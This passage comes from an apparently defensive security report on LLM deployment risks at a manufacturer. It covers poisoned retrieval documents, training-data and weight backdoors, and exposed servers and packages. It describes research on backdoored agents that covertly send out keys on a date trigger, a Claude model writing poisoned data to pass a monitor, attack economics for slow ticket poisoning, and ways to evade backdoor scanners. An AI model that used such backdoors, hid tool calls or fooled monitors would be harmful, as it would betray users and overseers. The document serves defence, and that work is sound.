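With the same login, the intruder could email the clerk as a colleague and say that the supplier has a new account. If the clerk believes one such email in five and the phone call again catches nine in ten, the chance is 0.2 × 0.1, or 2%. The email is more than four times as likely to work as the altered page is for any one payment. (All of these numbers are invented.)

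The page's one advantage over the email is that it stays in place. After five payments, the expected number of successes is 5 × 0.45%, or 2.25%, slightly more than for the single email. How long a false edit survives therefore matters about as much as how readily the model accepts it. The intruder can also send the email and alter the page, so that the page would support the email if the clerk asked the assistant to confirm the new account.

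The phone call protects the firm only if the clerk uses the number in the supplier record, which is why the intruder also changed the phone number on the wiki. The manufacturer should remove bank details from the wiki and have the assistant link to the supplier record instead.

### Controls on what enters the store

There is much less research on protecting the knowledge base than on attacking it. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) counted 42 papers on attacks that mainly target the knowledge base and four defences that mainly protect it or trace bad answers back to their source. Fortunately, the most useful controls are ordinary document management practices.

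The manufacturer can let all staff edit most of its wiki pages, because a false entry about the canteen, for example, would do little harm. Pages on payments, safety, access to systems and the choice of suppliers should each have a named owner, and a second person should approve changes before the new version enters the index. Only the indexing program should be able to write to the vector database.

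The results from He support checking documents before they enter the index. A filter that blocked every document missing from an approved list caused no measurable loss of accuracy on clean questions, although a variant with a different set-up lost 32 points. The filter didn't judge whether a document was true, so it would let through an altered page if the list held only page names. The list should record a checksum for each approved version, so that any edit removes the page from the index until somebody approves the new version.

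Text from outside the firm belongs in a separate store. The ticket agent can search old tickets, but the assistant that answers questions about company policy has no reason to. If an employee needs both, the application can show outside text under its own heading, with the sender's name. The same treatment applies to files that staff save from emails, which would otherwise look like the firm's own documents.

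Each answer should show its source, the date of that source and the person who approved it. Dates also help when a document is outdated through an honest mistake. In *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026), GPT-5.5 answered at least 92% of the questions in each field correctly on its own, but outdated documents led it to wrong answers in 74 of 83 medical cases and 12 of 46 legal ones. A firm shouldn't just tell its model to trust the newest document, because a freshly altered page has the newest date and the CorruptRAG attack works by presenting its text as more recent. A recent change to bank details, for example, is a reason to check them.

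Alerts limit how long a false edit stays in place. The firm could notify a page's owner when an account number or phone number changes, when someone edits a page outside their own department, or when several similar documents appear at once. The owner of the supplier page would then learn of the intruder's edit the same day. The alert must go to the owner and not only to the account that made the change, because the intruder controls that account.

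If the manufacturer finds a false edit, it should restore the last approved version and rebuild the index from it. It also has to delete anything its software generated from the false page, such as summaries, cached answers and saved memories, because these can still pass its text to the model. In He's experiment, the system built a graph of facts from its documents. When the text of a genuine amendment was blocked, its wording still reached the model through that graph in 14 of 16 measurable cases, and planted text reached it the same way. Finally, the manufacturer should search its logs for answers that used the page while it was false, warn the people who received them, and check any payments they made.

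## Judging the risk of poisoned training data and poisoned model weights

A planted training example is harder to find and undo than a false wiki page, because nobody can tell what a model will do by reading its weights. A firm therefore has to do most of its checking before it trains a model or installs someone else's.

### Three ways in

An attacker can poison a model through the public data its developer trained it on, the published weights, or the records a firm uses for its own fine-tuning.

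| Entry point | Who controls it | What the firm can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Public training data | Anyone who publishes on the web, and the developer who selects from it | Almost nothing |
| Published weights | The developer, and anyone who alters or hosts a copy | The file, its publisher and how the model behaves |
| The firm's fine-tuning data | Customers and staff who write the records, and whoever selects them | Every example |

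Anyone can put up a poisoned web page, but the attacker can't tell whether the developer's filters will keep it and can't control which firms later download the model. Those firms can't check whether the page was in the training data, because open-weight models come without the full dataset.

Many people besides the developer may have handled a model's weights. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* lists people who fine-tune a published model, merge it with another, write adapters for it (small files of extra weights) or quantise it (compress it to fit on cheaper hardware). Someone could also break into the site that distributes the model. According to the paper, a model's country of origin is not evidence for or against a backdoor. A firm that rules out Chinese models and then installs a compressed copy of an American one from an unknown account has probably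 not reduced the risk of a backdoor.

Altered weights can make an agent leak passwords or keys. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) describes SilentCall, an experiment in which researchers trained agents to work correctly until the computer's date reached a chosen year. From then on, in at least 99.6% of requests, the agents made the tool call the user needed and added a second one that sent out passwords or keys. The agents' visible replies never mentioned the second call, and standard alignment tests didn't detect the behavior, but monitoring the tool calls did. Because the trigger was a date, the attacker didn't have to send the victim anything to set off the leak.

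The third entry point is the only one where the manufacturer can read all the data, in this case support tickets, before it reaches the model. With thousands of tickets a quarter, the manufacturer probably won't read them all.

### How many examples a backdoor needs

Researchers used to measure poisoning as a percentage of the training data, which made large models look safe. If an attacker needed 0.1% of the data, they would have to plant hundreds of millions of words to poison a model trained on hundreds of billions.

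*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to make a model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared and behave normally otherwise.

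The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of their training data. A likely reason the extra clean data didn't prevent the backdoor is that clean text never contains the trigger, so it doesn't teach the model to ignore the trigger.

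Anyone can publish 250 web pages. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text.

Fine-tuning took fewer examples. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. They then fitted a formula to the results:

success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^b)

where n is the total number of examples and b the number of poisoned ones. For b = 30, it gives 80% with 1,000 examples in total, 78% with 10,000 and 76% with 100,000. A hundred times as much data therefore barely protects the model. For b = 10, the same increase cuts the success rate from 19% to 7%, so dilution does help against an attacker who has managed to plant only a few. Other formulas might fit the results about as well, and this one says nothing reliable outside the range they tested.

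In a second fine-tuning experiment, the trigger made GPT-3.5 Turbo answer in German. The success rate passed 80% with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, again almost regardless of the amount of clean data. The number of poisoned examples needed depended much more on the learning rate, which sets how far each example moves the weights, and ranged from 20 at the highest rate to 90 at the lowest.

Later work found an exception to the rule that only the number of poisoned examples matters. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* describes an attack that makes a model more favourable towards some person or idea. In that attack, 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000, so the share mattered rather than the number. An attacker who has to poison about 40% of a firm's data can't do it slowly and quietly. A firm can't know which rule will apply to the attack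 it faces, but it should plan for the worse case, in which a small fixed number of poisoned examples is enough.

Larger models may need even fewer examples. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* compared 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that the larger ones were significantly more susceptible to fine-tuning on harmful data.

### What these backdoors would and wouldn't give an attacker

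A model that writes gibberish on command is a nuisance, but Souly and colleagues tested no backdoor that made a model steal data, misuse a tool or pursue a subtle goal such as favouring one supplier. They leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more poisoned examples.

Souly and colleagues also didn't show that a backdoor planted in public data survives later safety training. They tried a small version of such training on models backdoored to switch to German, using German questions with English answers as examples. It brought the backdoor's success rate close to zero in a model with 6.9 billion parameters. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples cut it to below 30%. In earlier experiments at Anthropic, backdoors could survive safety training, particularly in larger models. Souly and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive. This uncertainty matters less for the manufacturer's own fine-tuning,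 because safety training doesn't normally follow it.

A working backdoor also has limited value to an attacker, because it meets only one of the five conditions for a harmful prompt injection, which is that the model follows the attacker's text. Injected text without a backdoor already hijacked Kimi K3.1 Pro between 13% and 50% of the time, depending on how one reads PromptArmor's figures. An outsider who can send tickets to such a model would do better to send a few dozen ordinary injections than to spend a year planting a backdoor.

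There are exceptions. A backdoor's trigger can be an ordinary phrase, so it passes a filter that looks for instructions. A backdoor would also be more useful against a model that resists prompt injection well. An employee who expects to be dismissed might want a backdoor that still works after they lose their login. Someone who uploads altered weights to a sharing site does the work once and may reach thousands of firms.

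### Why harmless-looking data may not be harmless

Firms that screen training data usually check one example or one batch at a time. Two studies from autumn 2026 give reasons to expect less from this kind of screening.

In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) told a Claude model to write training data that would make a small research model misbehave while passing a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production. Claude could practise against the monitor, and given enough attempts it succeeded, mostly by hiding the behaviour in fiction and role play.

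The manufacturer is better placed than an AI developer to filter out poisoned training data. Support tickets shouldn't contain fiction, so a reviewer can remove it without deciding whether it is dangerous. An outsider also can't test poisoned text against the manufacturer's filter unless it is one that anyone can download.

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports a more awkward result, because the data does little harm by itself. The researchers instructed a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on them alone never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users and fine-tuned another fresh copy on the combined set. This copy answered prompts mentioning Michael in German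 72% of the time and all other prompts in English.

The paper's explanation is that the task and the name always occur together in the poisoned lists, and the model associates the odd behaviour with the task. Clean lists show the same task without the behaviour, so the model associates the behaviour with the name instead, and the name becomes the trigger.

The effect also appeared with more worrying behaviour. A model trained on examples of cheating at tasks, under a system prompt that asked for cheating, gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under that prompt. Adding honest examples with a normal prompt to the training data raised this to 15.7%. Clarke and colleagues worked mainly with two small models and data built for the purpose. One of the models needed about 500 poisoned number lists before it learned to answer in German. They haven't shown that the effect occurs in large models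 or with a company's records.

A support archive has the right structure for this kind of backdoor, though, because if all the planted tickets carry one customer's name, everybody else's tickets supply the contrast. The manufacturer could fine-tune a test copy on a suspicious batch, find nothing wrong, and still get a backdoor after adding the batch to the rest. It therefore has to test the model it will use, after training on the full set.

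### Two planted tickets a week

Suppose an attacker tries slow poisoning on the manufacturer by filing two planted tickets a week. It takes about 125 weeks, or nearly two and a half years, to reach 250. If staff have a 1% chance of noticing each one, independently of the others, the chance that they notice none is

0.99^250 ≈ 8%.

But 250 is the number for training a model from scratch. The fine-tuning experiments point to 50 to 90, which changes the picture considerably. Here is the chance that nobody notices any of the planted tickets:

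| Planted tickets needed | Time at two a week | 0.1% chance of noticing each | 1% chance | 5% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 weeks | 95% | 61% | 8% |
| 90 | 45 weeks | 91% | 40% | 1% |
| 250 | 125 weeks | 78% | 8% | Below 0.001% |
| 500 | 250 weeks | 61% | 0.7% | Practically zero |

If nobody reads the tickets before training, the first of these detection rates is the realistic one, and the attacker will probably succeed. The manufacturer could reach 5% by having somebody read one ticket in twenty, chosen at random, provided that person recognises every planted ticket they read. If they recognise only one in five, the rate falls back to 1%.

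This calculation ignores timing. An attacker who files all 250 tickets in one week has the same 8% chance of going unnoticed, if staff still notice each ticket with a probability of 1%. Filing them slowly helps only because a sudden flood would make staff look more closely, and it takes months, during which the firm may change its software or its plans.

Assuming independence can overstate or understate the attacker's chance of success. Planted tickets share a trigger, so a reviewer who understands one can search for the others, and all the attacker's work is lost. But if reviewers see nothing odd in the first ticket, they will probably see nothing odd in the other 249, and the attacker's chance is much better than 8%.

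The number of planted tickets the model is trained on also depends on the firm's training method. At two a week, the attacker plants 26 a quarter. If the manufacturer starts from the original downloaded weights each time and trains only on the latest quarter, the total never exceeds 26, which would have been enough in the GPT-3.5 Turbo experiments only at high learning rates. If it trains on the whole archive, the number grows without limit. Continuing from last quarter's model could be nearly as bad, since each round of training adds more planted tickets. Souly and colleagues found that poison works best when it is evenly spread through the training and fades when only clean data follows. Starting afresh with recent tickets means losing some useful examples, but it limits slow poisoning even if nobody detects it.

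A customer writes only the question in a support ticket, whereas the attacker in the experiments wrote both the question and the answer. The calculation leaves out this obstacle, which is probably more important than detection. Fine-tuning on resolved tickets normally teaches the model to produce the reply, which support staff write. An outsider would have to get staff to give the desired answer 50 times, which is hard if that answer discloses a password.

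This obstacle could disappear if the manufacturer trains on the full text of each ticket, because the model then also learns to continue the customer's words. An attacker could also get around it through prompt injection, because the manufacturer's agent answers some tickets itself. If the attacker steers those replies, they could be archived as examples of good support, and the next model would learn from them. Support staff need neither route because they write the replies and mark the tickets as resolved, which makes an insider a more plausible slow poisoner than a customer.

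An outsider also can't see whether the firm kept the tickets or trained on them, and won't know whether the trigger works until they try it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the tickets survive the firm's cleaning, a 70% chance that training goes ahead, and a 50% chance that the trigger then works. The combined chance is 17.5%, before counting the risk of being noticed. With 250 tickets, which have an 8% chance of staying unnoticed, the attacker's overall chance falls to 1.4%. With 50 tickets, which have a 61% chance, it is about 11%. These probabilities are invented. An attacker who succeeds still has only a model that reacts to a phrase.

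There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of a criminal making money from poisoned training data or a backdoor in a language model's weights. *Compositional Threat Analysis* searched the public evidence up to 5 August 2026 for an attack in which a dormant backdoor, planted by any route, was later triggered and caused destruction. It found the separate steps in experiments, and some in real incidents, but no attack that combined them all. This is only moderately reassuring, because a working backdoor is designed to be hard to notice and few firms would know how to look for one. Still, the economics also suggest that such crimes are unlikely, since thieves have quicker options and the people with a reason to wait two years are mostly spies and saboteurs.

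### Checking weights before installing them

The easiest protection is to download weights from the developer's own account and compare the checksum with one the developer publishes somewhere else. A checksum shown beside a stranger's copy proves only that the file arrived intact. If the firm needs a compressed version, anyone who can run the server can routinely make one from the original. The firm should record the exact version it downloads, because a publisher can replace a file under the same name.

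None of this reveals a backdoor that the developer trained in, knowingly or not. For that, researchers are building scanners.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that needs no knowledge of the trigger or of what it does. Models memorise some of their training data, and backdoored models are especially prone to repeating the poisoned examples, so the scanner feeds the model the special markers of its chat format and searches the output for suspicious strings. It then tests whether each string acts like a trigger, which tends to hold the model's attention whatever the rest of the prompt contains and to make the output much more predictable. The scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger, since fragments of it often work too.

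*Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that the scanner caught 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. That is a good result for a first tool, but 13 clean models are too few to show that the false-alarm rate is low. A scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still pass all 13 about one time in twenty. The false-alarm rate matters because poisoned models are presumably rare. If one download in a thousand were poisoned and the scanner wrongly flagged 1% of clean models, a firm would see about eleven false alarms for every poisoned model it caught.

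Microsoft tested the scanner on models of up to 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading open-weight models. It says the scanner works best when the trigger produces one fixed response and may miss other kinds of backdoor. It recommends using it as one defence among several.

Later tests confirm that the type of backdoor matters. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried the idea behind the scanner on a model whose trigger was a topic, an obsessive interest in Harry Potter, instead of a fixed string. Only one of 512 texts sampled from the model related to the backdoor. The texts were sampled without Microsoft's chat markers, so the result bears more on the scanner's premise than on the finished tool. Qin, Hua and colleagues knew what the backdoor did and only had to find its trigger, an advantage a firm wouldn't have. They could reconstruct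 triggers based on meaning in toy examples but not in more realistic ones.

A different scanner reads the weights without running the model. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), it found part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small models. When an attacker knew the method and trained the model to evade it, the scanner found no part of the trigger in any of 16 backdoors, and the evasion did not make the backdoors less effective.

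A scan is still worth running if it takes an afternoon, because it will catch an attacker who copied a published recipe. But a clean result should not change what the firm lets the model do, because a careful attacker can download the same scanner and adjust the weights until they pass.

### Controls on fine-tuning data

The manufacturer has more control over its own tickets. For each training example, it should record which ticket it came from, who wrote the question and the reply, and who approved it. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* proposes that AI companies track all training data in a way nobody can secretly alter, and save it for auditors of the finished model. A firm that trains once a quarter can do this with just a write-once copy of the training set and a checksum.

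With those records, the firm can limit how much any one person contributes. If no customer may supply more than five examples, an attacker who needs 50 has to run ten convincing customer accounts. Limiting each employee's replies is harder because a small support team writes them all, but a second person can read a sample of each colleague's tickets. The agent's replies should stay out of the training set unless a person has checked them.

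Another easy step is to replace names, signatures and reference numbers with neutral placeholders, which also protects customers' privacy. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from all the examples in their German experiment, the backdoor disappeared in all nine versions they tried. They suggest standardising such features as a defence for mixed data, though they haven't tested it as one. Standardising them wouldn't remove a trigger made of ordinary words.

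If the firm waits three months before training on new tickets, it has time to discover that a customer account was fake or that an employee left under suspicion. The training data will then include less about the newest products, which is a reason to supply that information through retrieval.

Before and after each fine-tune, the manufacturer should ask the model the same set of questions and compare the answers. The questions should cover the behavior it least wants to change, such as which tools the agent calls, what it does with passwords, and how it treats an invoice with new bank details. General benchmark scores are not a reliable way to detect poisoning. In one of Souly and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning without any poison cut the score on a set of easy science questions from 95% to 50%, partly because the model stopped giving its answers in the expected format. The poisoned version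 scored 75%, so anyone choosing between the two by score would have picked the model with the backdoor.

Fixed questions won't contain an unknown trigger, but if an attacker planted one through the tickets, the manufacturer has the data that contains it, unlike someone who downloads a finished model. The manufacturer can run the old and new models on the whole training set, with dummy tools that log calls and do nothing, and read the cases where the two behave most differently. It can also add names and unusual phrases from the tickets to its fixed questions, because in Clarke and colleagues' experiments the behaviour appeared even on questions unrelated to the training task. Most of the differences will be harmless, since fine-tuning was meant to change the model's replies, but an unexpected tool call is much easier to spot than odd wording.

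The firm should keep the original weights, each fine-tuned version and the exact data used to train it. If it discovers planted tickets, it can go back to a version trained before the first was planted. With slow poisoning that version may be two years old, so it is usually better to remove the tickets and retrain from the original weights. Corrective training is quicker, but in GPT-3.5 Turbo it weakened the backdoor without eliminating it, and the firm would first have to know what behaviour to correct.

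### Whether to fine-tune at all

Not fine-tuning would remove the risk of poisoned fine-tuning data, so the manufacturer should ask what it gets from the quarterly run. If the aim is for the model to use staff's solutions to earlier problems, retrieval can fetch the relevant tickets when a question comes in. With retrieval, the firm can delete a bad ticket the same day, show the employee which ticket an answer came from, and keep each department's permissions in place.

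Retrieval can be easier to poison than training data. One well-placed document can be enough, compared with dozens of training examples, and the false answer may appear the next morning. But the damage is usually limited to questions on that document's subject, and the firm can find the document and easily remove it. That makes it a better risk to accept than poisoned training data, which can take a year to plant and may never be discovered.

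Fine-tuning makes more sense for teaching a model habits, such as following a house style or sorting tickets into categories, than for teaching it facts. A good system prompt with a few examples often teaches those habits well enough, so the firm should try that first. If it still wants to fine-tune, a few hundred examples that staff wrote or checked for the purpose are much easier to defend against poisoning than every ticket from the past three months.

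The manufacturer also has no reason to use the fine-tuned weights in all three of its systems. It can train an adapter, load it only for the ticket agent, and run the chat system and the invoice assistant on the original model. A customer's ticket from January could still affect how the agent answers tickets in April, but it could no longer change how the assistant reads invoices.

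## Securing the servers, software and accounts around the model

An attacker who breaks into the model's server, its software or a staff account can take data and passwords directly, without planting a malicious ticket. The best-documented losses involving language models happened this way. Of the 20 real incidents in Intrinsec's collection, four involve software packages, three involve stolen computing power, two involve ordinary flaws in AI applications, and two involve leaks of chat histories or usage data. Only two involve indirect prompt injection. One is the hidden prompts behind "Summarize with AI" buttons, and the other is malware containing fake error messages to mislead analysts who examine it with a language model.

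Intrinsec chose cases it found noteworthy, so these counts aren't rates. One of its "real incidents" was a security company's experiment. Ordinary intrusions are also easier to recognise than prompt injections, since a firm will notice a $100,000 cloud bill.

### Model servers open to the internet

Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models, has no built-in login. By default it accepts connections only from its own machine, but changing one setting opens it to the internet, where anyone who finds the server can use the model. These servers are easy to find because search engines such as Shodan and Censys scan the internet and list the servers that respond.

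Counts of open Ollama servers range from about 25,000 to 300,000, partly because they measure different things. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint study with Censys, found 175,108 addresses over 293 days. More than a third appeared only once, and about 23,000 made up the persistent core. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* describes a single Shodan search in April 2026 that found just over 25,000, up from 1,139 the previous September, though Shodan has also become better at recognising Ollama. The highest figure is an estimate by the security company Cyera.

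Censys (2026) counts more than 294,000 addresses that expose at least one of 43 AI tools, up from about 183,000 nine months earlier. Many open servers probably belong to hobbyists, since 56% of the addresses SentinelLABS studied were on networks that include home broadband. The counts therefore don't show how many firms have left a server open.

Strangers can find an open server within hours. In an experiment described in *LLMjacking* (2026), a researcher disguised a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobby computer, as a powerful AI server. Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, listed it within three hours, and it received 113,000 requests in a month. The visitors used what they thought was a free model to process technical documents and write erotic novels, and didn't try to take over the machine.

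Some attackers sell access to other people's model servers. In *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, Cohen and Fogel (2026) describe 35,000 attack sessions by several groups, over about 40 days, against a decoy set up by their company, Pillar Security. One operation scanned for open servers running Ollama or vLLM, two common programs for serving models, and tested them two to eight hours after they appeared in public scans. It then sold access through a website at 40% to 60% below the normal price.

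By late January, 60% of the traffic came from a different group that was looking for MCP servers, which connect models to files, databases and other tools. An open MCP server is worse for a firm than an open model because the attacker can call the tools without tricking the model. An open chat system with retrieval is nearly as bad. SentinelLABS notes that a stranger could ask it which API keys (passwords that programs use) appear in the firm's code. It also reports that 48% of the Ollama hosts advertised tool calling, but this only means that the model can write tool calls, not that any tools are connected.

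Some visitors want a free model to use in attacks on other people. *LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) describes an open Ollama server that powered an automated hacking tool in June 2026. The tool was still in development and attacked only private practice systems. According to Techzine, a group linked to China runs open-weight models on hacked machines to avoid monitoring by commercial services.

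The manufacturer should give its model server no public address and regularly scan its own addresses from outside, because someone who opens a port for a test may forget to close it. The server should also require internal users to log in. Otherwise, an employee or an intruder on the office network can query the model directly, bypassing the chat application's permission checks and logs.

### What stolen computing costs and earns

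The largest known bills come from stolen cloud credentials. Thieves use them to run commercial models at the victim's expense, a practice security companies call LLMjacking. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes cases that Google's Mandiant unit investigated. Muncaster (2026), in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, quotes the report's finding that charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day in some cases. Clark repeats an older figure of $46,000 a day, which his company, Sysdig, modelled as a worst case in 2024.

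One reseller sold unlimited access for about $60 a month while running up almost $1 million in charges for a victim (Sugue, 2026, *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*). A legitimate plan costs $100 to $250 a month (Juma, 2026, *The LLMJacked cloud bill is affecting SA organisations*). The reseller earns far less than the victim is billed, since taking in $1 million at $60 a month would require nearly 16,700 monthly subscriptions. About 417 would match the $25,000 that, on the earlier assumptions, an attacker keeps from a typical payment fraud.

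A thief earns less from a self-hosted model, because the hardware limits how much anyone can steal. Suppose a server like the manufacturer's would cost $20 an hour to rent. A month of continuous use would be worth $14,400, and a thief who sold all of it at a 40% to 60% discount would collect between $5,760 and $8,640. If the manufacturer owns the server, its loss is mostly electricity and slower answers for staff.

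That limit doesn't apply to a firm's cloud account. In several of Mandiant's cases, the intruders switched on the cloud provider's AI services, which the victim had never used. A firm that runs an open-weight model in a private cloud could therefore receive a huge bill for commercial models. Juma passes on Google's advice to deny every permission the firm doesn't need, including access to AI services it doesn't use.

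### Compromised packages

Developers build a model server largely from packages, pieces of other people's code that they download from public registries. An attacker who can publish a new version of a package can run code at every firm that installs it.

LiteLLM is a gateway that passes requests from a firm's applications to different models, so it often holds the keys to all of them. In March 2026, attackers obtained the credentials for publishing it and released two backdoored versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8. According to Trend Micro's analysis, which Intrinsec summarises, the code stole cloud credentials, keys for logging in to servers, and secrets from Kubernetes, a system that manages software across many machines. Investigators blamed a criminal group called TeamPCP. A bug in the malicious code could make it start copies of itself until the machine became unstable.

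In June, attackers added a fake dependency called easy-day-js to Mastra, which the installer fetched automatically. Microsoft attributed the attack to a North Korean state group. The dependency ran a script during installation that stole credentials, access tokens and secrets from developers' computers and build servers, so developers could become victims without using Mastra in an application.

Even the leading AI companies are exposed to this kind of attack. In May 2026, attackers stole some credentials from a few of OpenAI's internal code repositories through an attack on TanStack, a set of web development packages. The attack was also blamed on TeamPCP. OpenAI found no evidence that the attackers had reached user data, but it had to replace the certificates that prove its apps are genuine.

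The economics favor the attacker because one malicious release reaches thousands of firms with no extra work for each, whereas payment fraud requires some work on every target. The thieves can find out afterwards whose keys they have and sell the access they don't want to use. At the average asking price of $671 that SANS cites, access to 100 networks would bring in about $67,000.

The main control is pinning, which means listing the exact version and checksum of every package so that the installer accepts nothing else. A firm with LiteLLM pinned to an earlier version would not have received the backdoor automatically. Pinning doesn't help a firm that approves the malicious version, so it is sensible to wait about a week before approving routine updates, in case someone else finds a problem. Signatures show who published a package but offer little protection if the attacker has also stolen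 the publisher's signing credentials. Blocking installation scripts would have stopped the Mastra code from running during installation, though some legitimate packages need them.

Delaying an update that fixes a known security flaw is dangerous. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* reports that attackers exploited a critical flaw in LiteLLM within five days of its disclosure. Someone at the firm has to read the security notices and decide which updates are urgent.

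### Flaws in the software and in model files

New AI tools often have familiar kinds of security flaws. Langflow, a tool for building AI workflows, used the file names that users supplied with their uploads without checking them. An attacker could upload a file without logging in, choose a name that put it in a sensitive place on the server, and potentially use it to run code. Criminals have exploited this flaw. Censys counts 18 published vulnerabilities in Langflow between 2024 and 2026, 14 of them with a severity score above 8 out of 10. Four are on the US cybersecurity agency CISA's list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. The number of Langflow servers open to the internet grew by 169% in nine months.

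A firm can't count on attackers being unfamiliar with these products. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* reports that attackers who targeted decoys of LiteLLM, Langflow, Ollama and other products had adapted their tools to the inner workings of each one. According to eSecurity Planet's *Censys Finds AI/LLM Tool Exposures Up More Than 60%*, attackers are also exploiting an SQL injection flaw in LiteLLM that requires no login.

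LangGraph, a framework for building agents, saves an agent's progress in a database. Researchers at Check Point demonstrated that an attacker who controls a search filter could inject database commands (CVE-2025-67644) and then run code when LangGraph loads malicious saved data (CVE-2026-28277). The attack affects self-hosted installations that use SQLite, and a similar injection flaw affects those that use Redis (CVE-2026-27022). LangChain's managed service is not vulnerable. Intrinsec lists no victims. The manufacturer should check which database its agent uses, upgrade LangGraph, and keep users from supplying the filter.

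A flaw in Ollama shows why routine updates are worthwhile. *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026) explains that an attacker could read parts of the server's memory with three requests and no login (CVE-2026-7482). The memory could contain system prompts, API keys and other users' conversations. Ollama fixed the flaw in version 0.17.1 on 25 February 2026, and Cyera disclosed it on 5 May, so a firm that updated every month had the fix before the details became public. On Windows, NewMaxx advised switching off Ollama's automatic updates because the updater itself had unpatched flaws at the time.

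Model files can also contain malicious code. Python's pickle format stores an object as a series of steps for rebuilding it, and these steps can include calls to almost any function. Loading a malicious pickle file can therefore run the attacker's code with the model server's permissions, even if the model inside works normally. vLLM had a related flaw (CVE-2025-32444), in which an optional component accepted pickled data over the network. Its developers fixed this in version 0.8.5.

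Safetensors, the format ANSSI recommends, avoids the risk that loading a model file will run malicious code hidden in it. If a model is available only as a pickle file, the firm should convert it on an isolated machine that holds no passwords, since converting the file means loading it. Some models also include their own Python code, which the loading software can run if the user allows it. Safetensors does not protect against that code, so the firm should leave the option off or have someone read the code first.

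A model file that contains no executable code can still exploit a bug in the program that reads it. The Ollama flaw was in the code that loads files in GGUF, a format for compressed models. The firm should therefore keep its loading software up to date and let only a few administrators add models to the server. The firm also can't tell from a safe format whether someone has altered the weights to change the model's behaviour.

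### Stolen staff accounts

An intruder with a stolen staff login can ask the internal model to find and summarise anything that account can read. The intruder doesn't need prompt injection, and checking permissions at retrieval doesn't prevent the attack, because the account is allowed to read the files.

Attackers can get into an account without the password by stealing a session token, which a website uses to recognise someone who has already logged in. In January 2026, researchers described 16 browser extensions that posed as productivity tools for ChatGPT and stole users' tokens. The thieves could then open victims' accounts and read past conversations. The same method would work on an internal chat page, and a second login factor doesn't necessarily stop it, because the token is issued after login. Intrinsec's collection has no confirmed case of an intruder searching a company's files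 through a self-hosted assistant, so there is less evidence for this route than for open servers or malicious packages.

The danger comes from permissions that are broader than anyone intended. Suppose a purchasing clerk's account can open 200,000 files, and 20 of them contain something an intruder could use, such as a password list or a salary table. An intruder who opened files at random, one a minute for eight hours, would see 480 of them and have about a 5% chance of finding any of the 20.

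An intruder with a stolen login can read folder names and use keyword search, but has to guess the right words, open the results and work out what each document means. An assistant with retrieval searches by meaning and explains the results, so it can find a useful file with an uninformative name in seconds. If it finds ten of 20 useful files in an hour, the login has become far more valuable, although its permissions haven't changed.

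This is why firms could get away with untidy permissions for so long. Tidying them takes weeks and had little visible benefit as long as nobody found the misplaced files. Before the manufacturer connects a file share to its model, it should search the share for passwords, personnel files and contracts, and correct the permissions. It can also start by indexing a few checked folders, instead of indexing everything and removing the mistakes later.

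Confidentiality labels are a weak safeguard. In early 2026, a bug made Microsoft 365 Copilot summarise emails in users' Drafts and Sent Items folders despite labels meant to prevent this. Users saw only their own mail, but an intruder in one of their accounts could have asked for the same summaries.

To make accounts harder to steal, the firm can require a hardware key or passkey at login, let staff install only approved browser extensions, and end sessions after a few hours. It should also set an alert for unusual searches, such as a purchasing clerk asking about salaries, server passwords and merger plans within ten minutes. The clerk may just be curious, but someone else may be using the account, so the security team needs a way to end all of its sessions immediately, on every device.

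### The controls in order of cost

The table starts with the cheapest controls. The estimates of the work involved are rough guesses for a firm like the manufacturer.

| Control | Work involved | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| No public address | A firewall change and a monthly scan from outside | Reach the server from the office network |
| Login on every endpoint | A day or two per service | Use a stolen login or key |
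| Pinned and signed packages | A few days, then a review of each update | Get a malicious release past the reviewer |
| Safe file formats | A rule for downloads and an isolated machine for conversions | Exploit a bug in the loading software |
| Patching | A day a month, plus urgent fixes | Use flaws that have no fix yet |
| Separate credentials for each service | A week or two to replace shared keys | Misuse the one service whose key they stole |
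| Spending and rate limits | A few weeks of usage data to choose the limits | Stay below the limits |
| Short retention of chat logs | Agreement between security, legal and technical staff | Steal the most recent logs |

The firm must require a login for the vector database and the tools as well as the model. Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* describes an intruder who got into a decoy LiteLLM gateway with the default placeholder key. Before the gateway goes live, the firm should replace any key that appears in the software's public instructions, because attackers can look it up.

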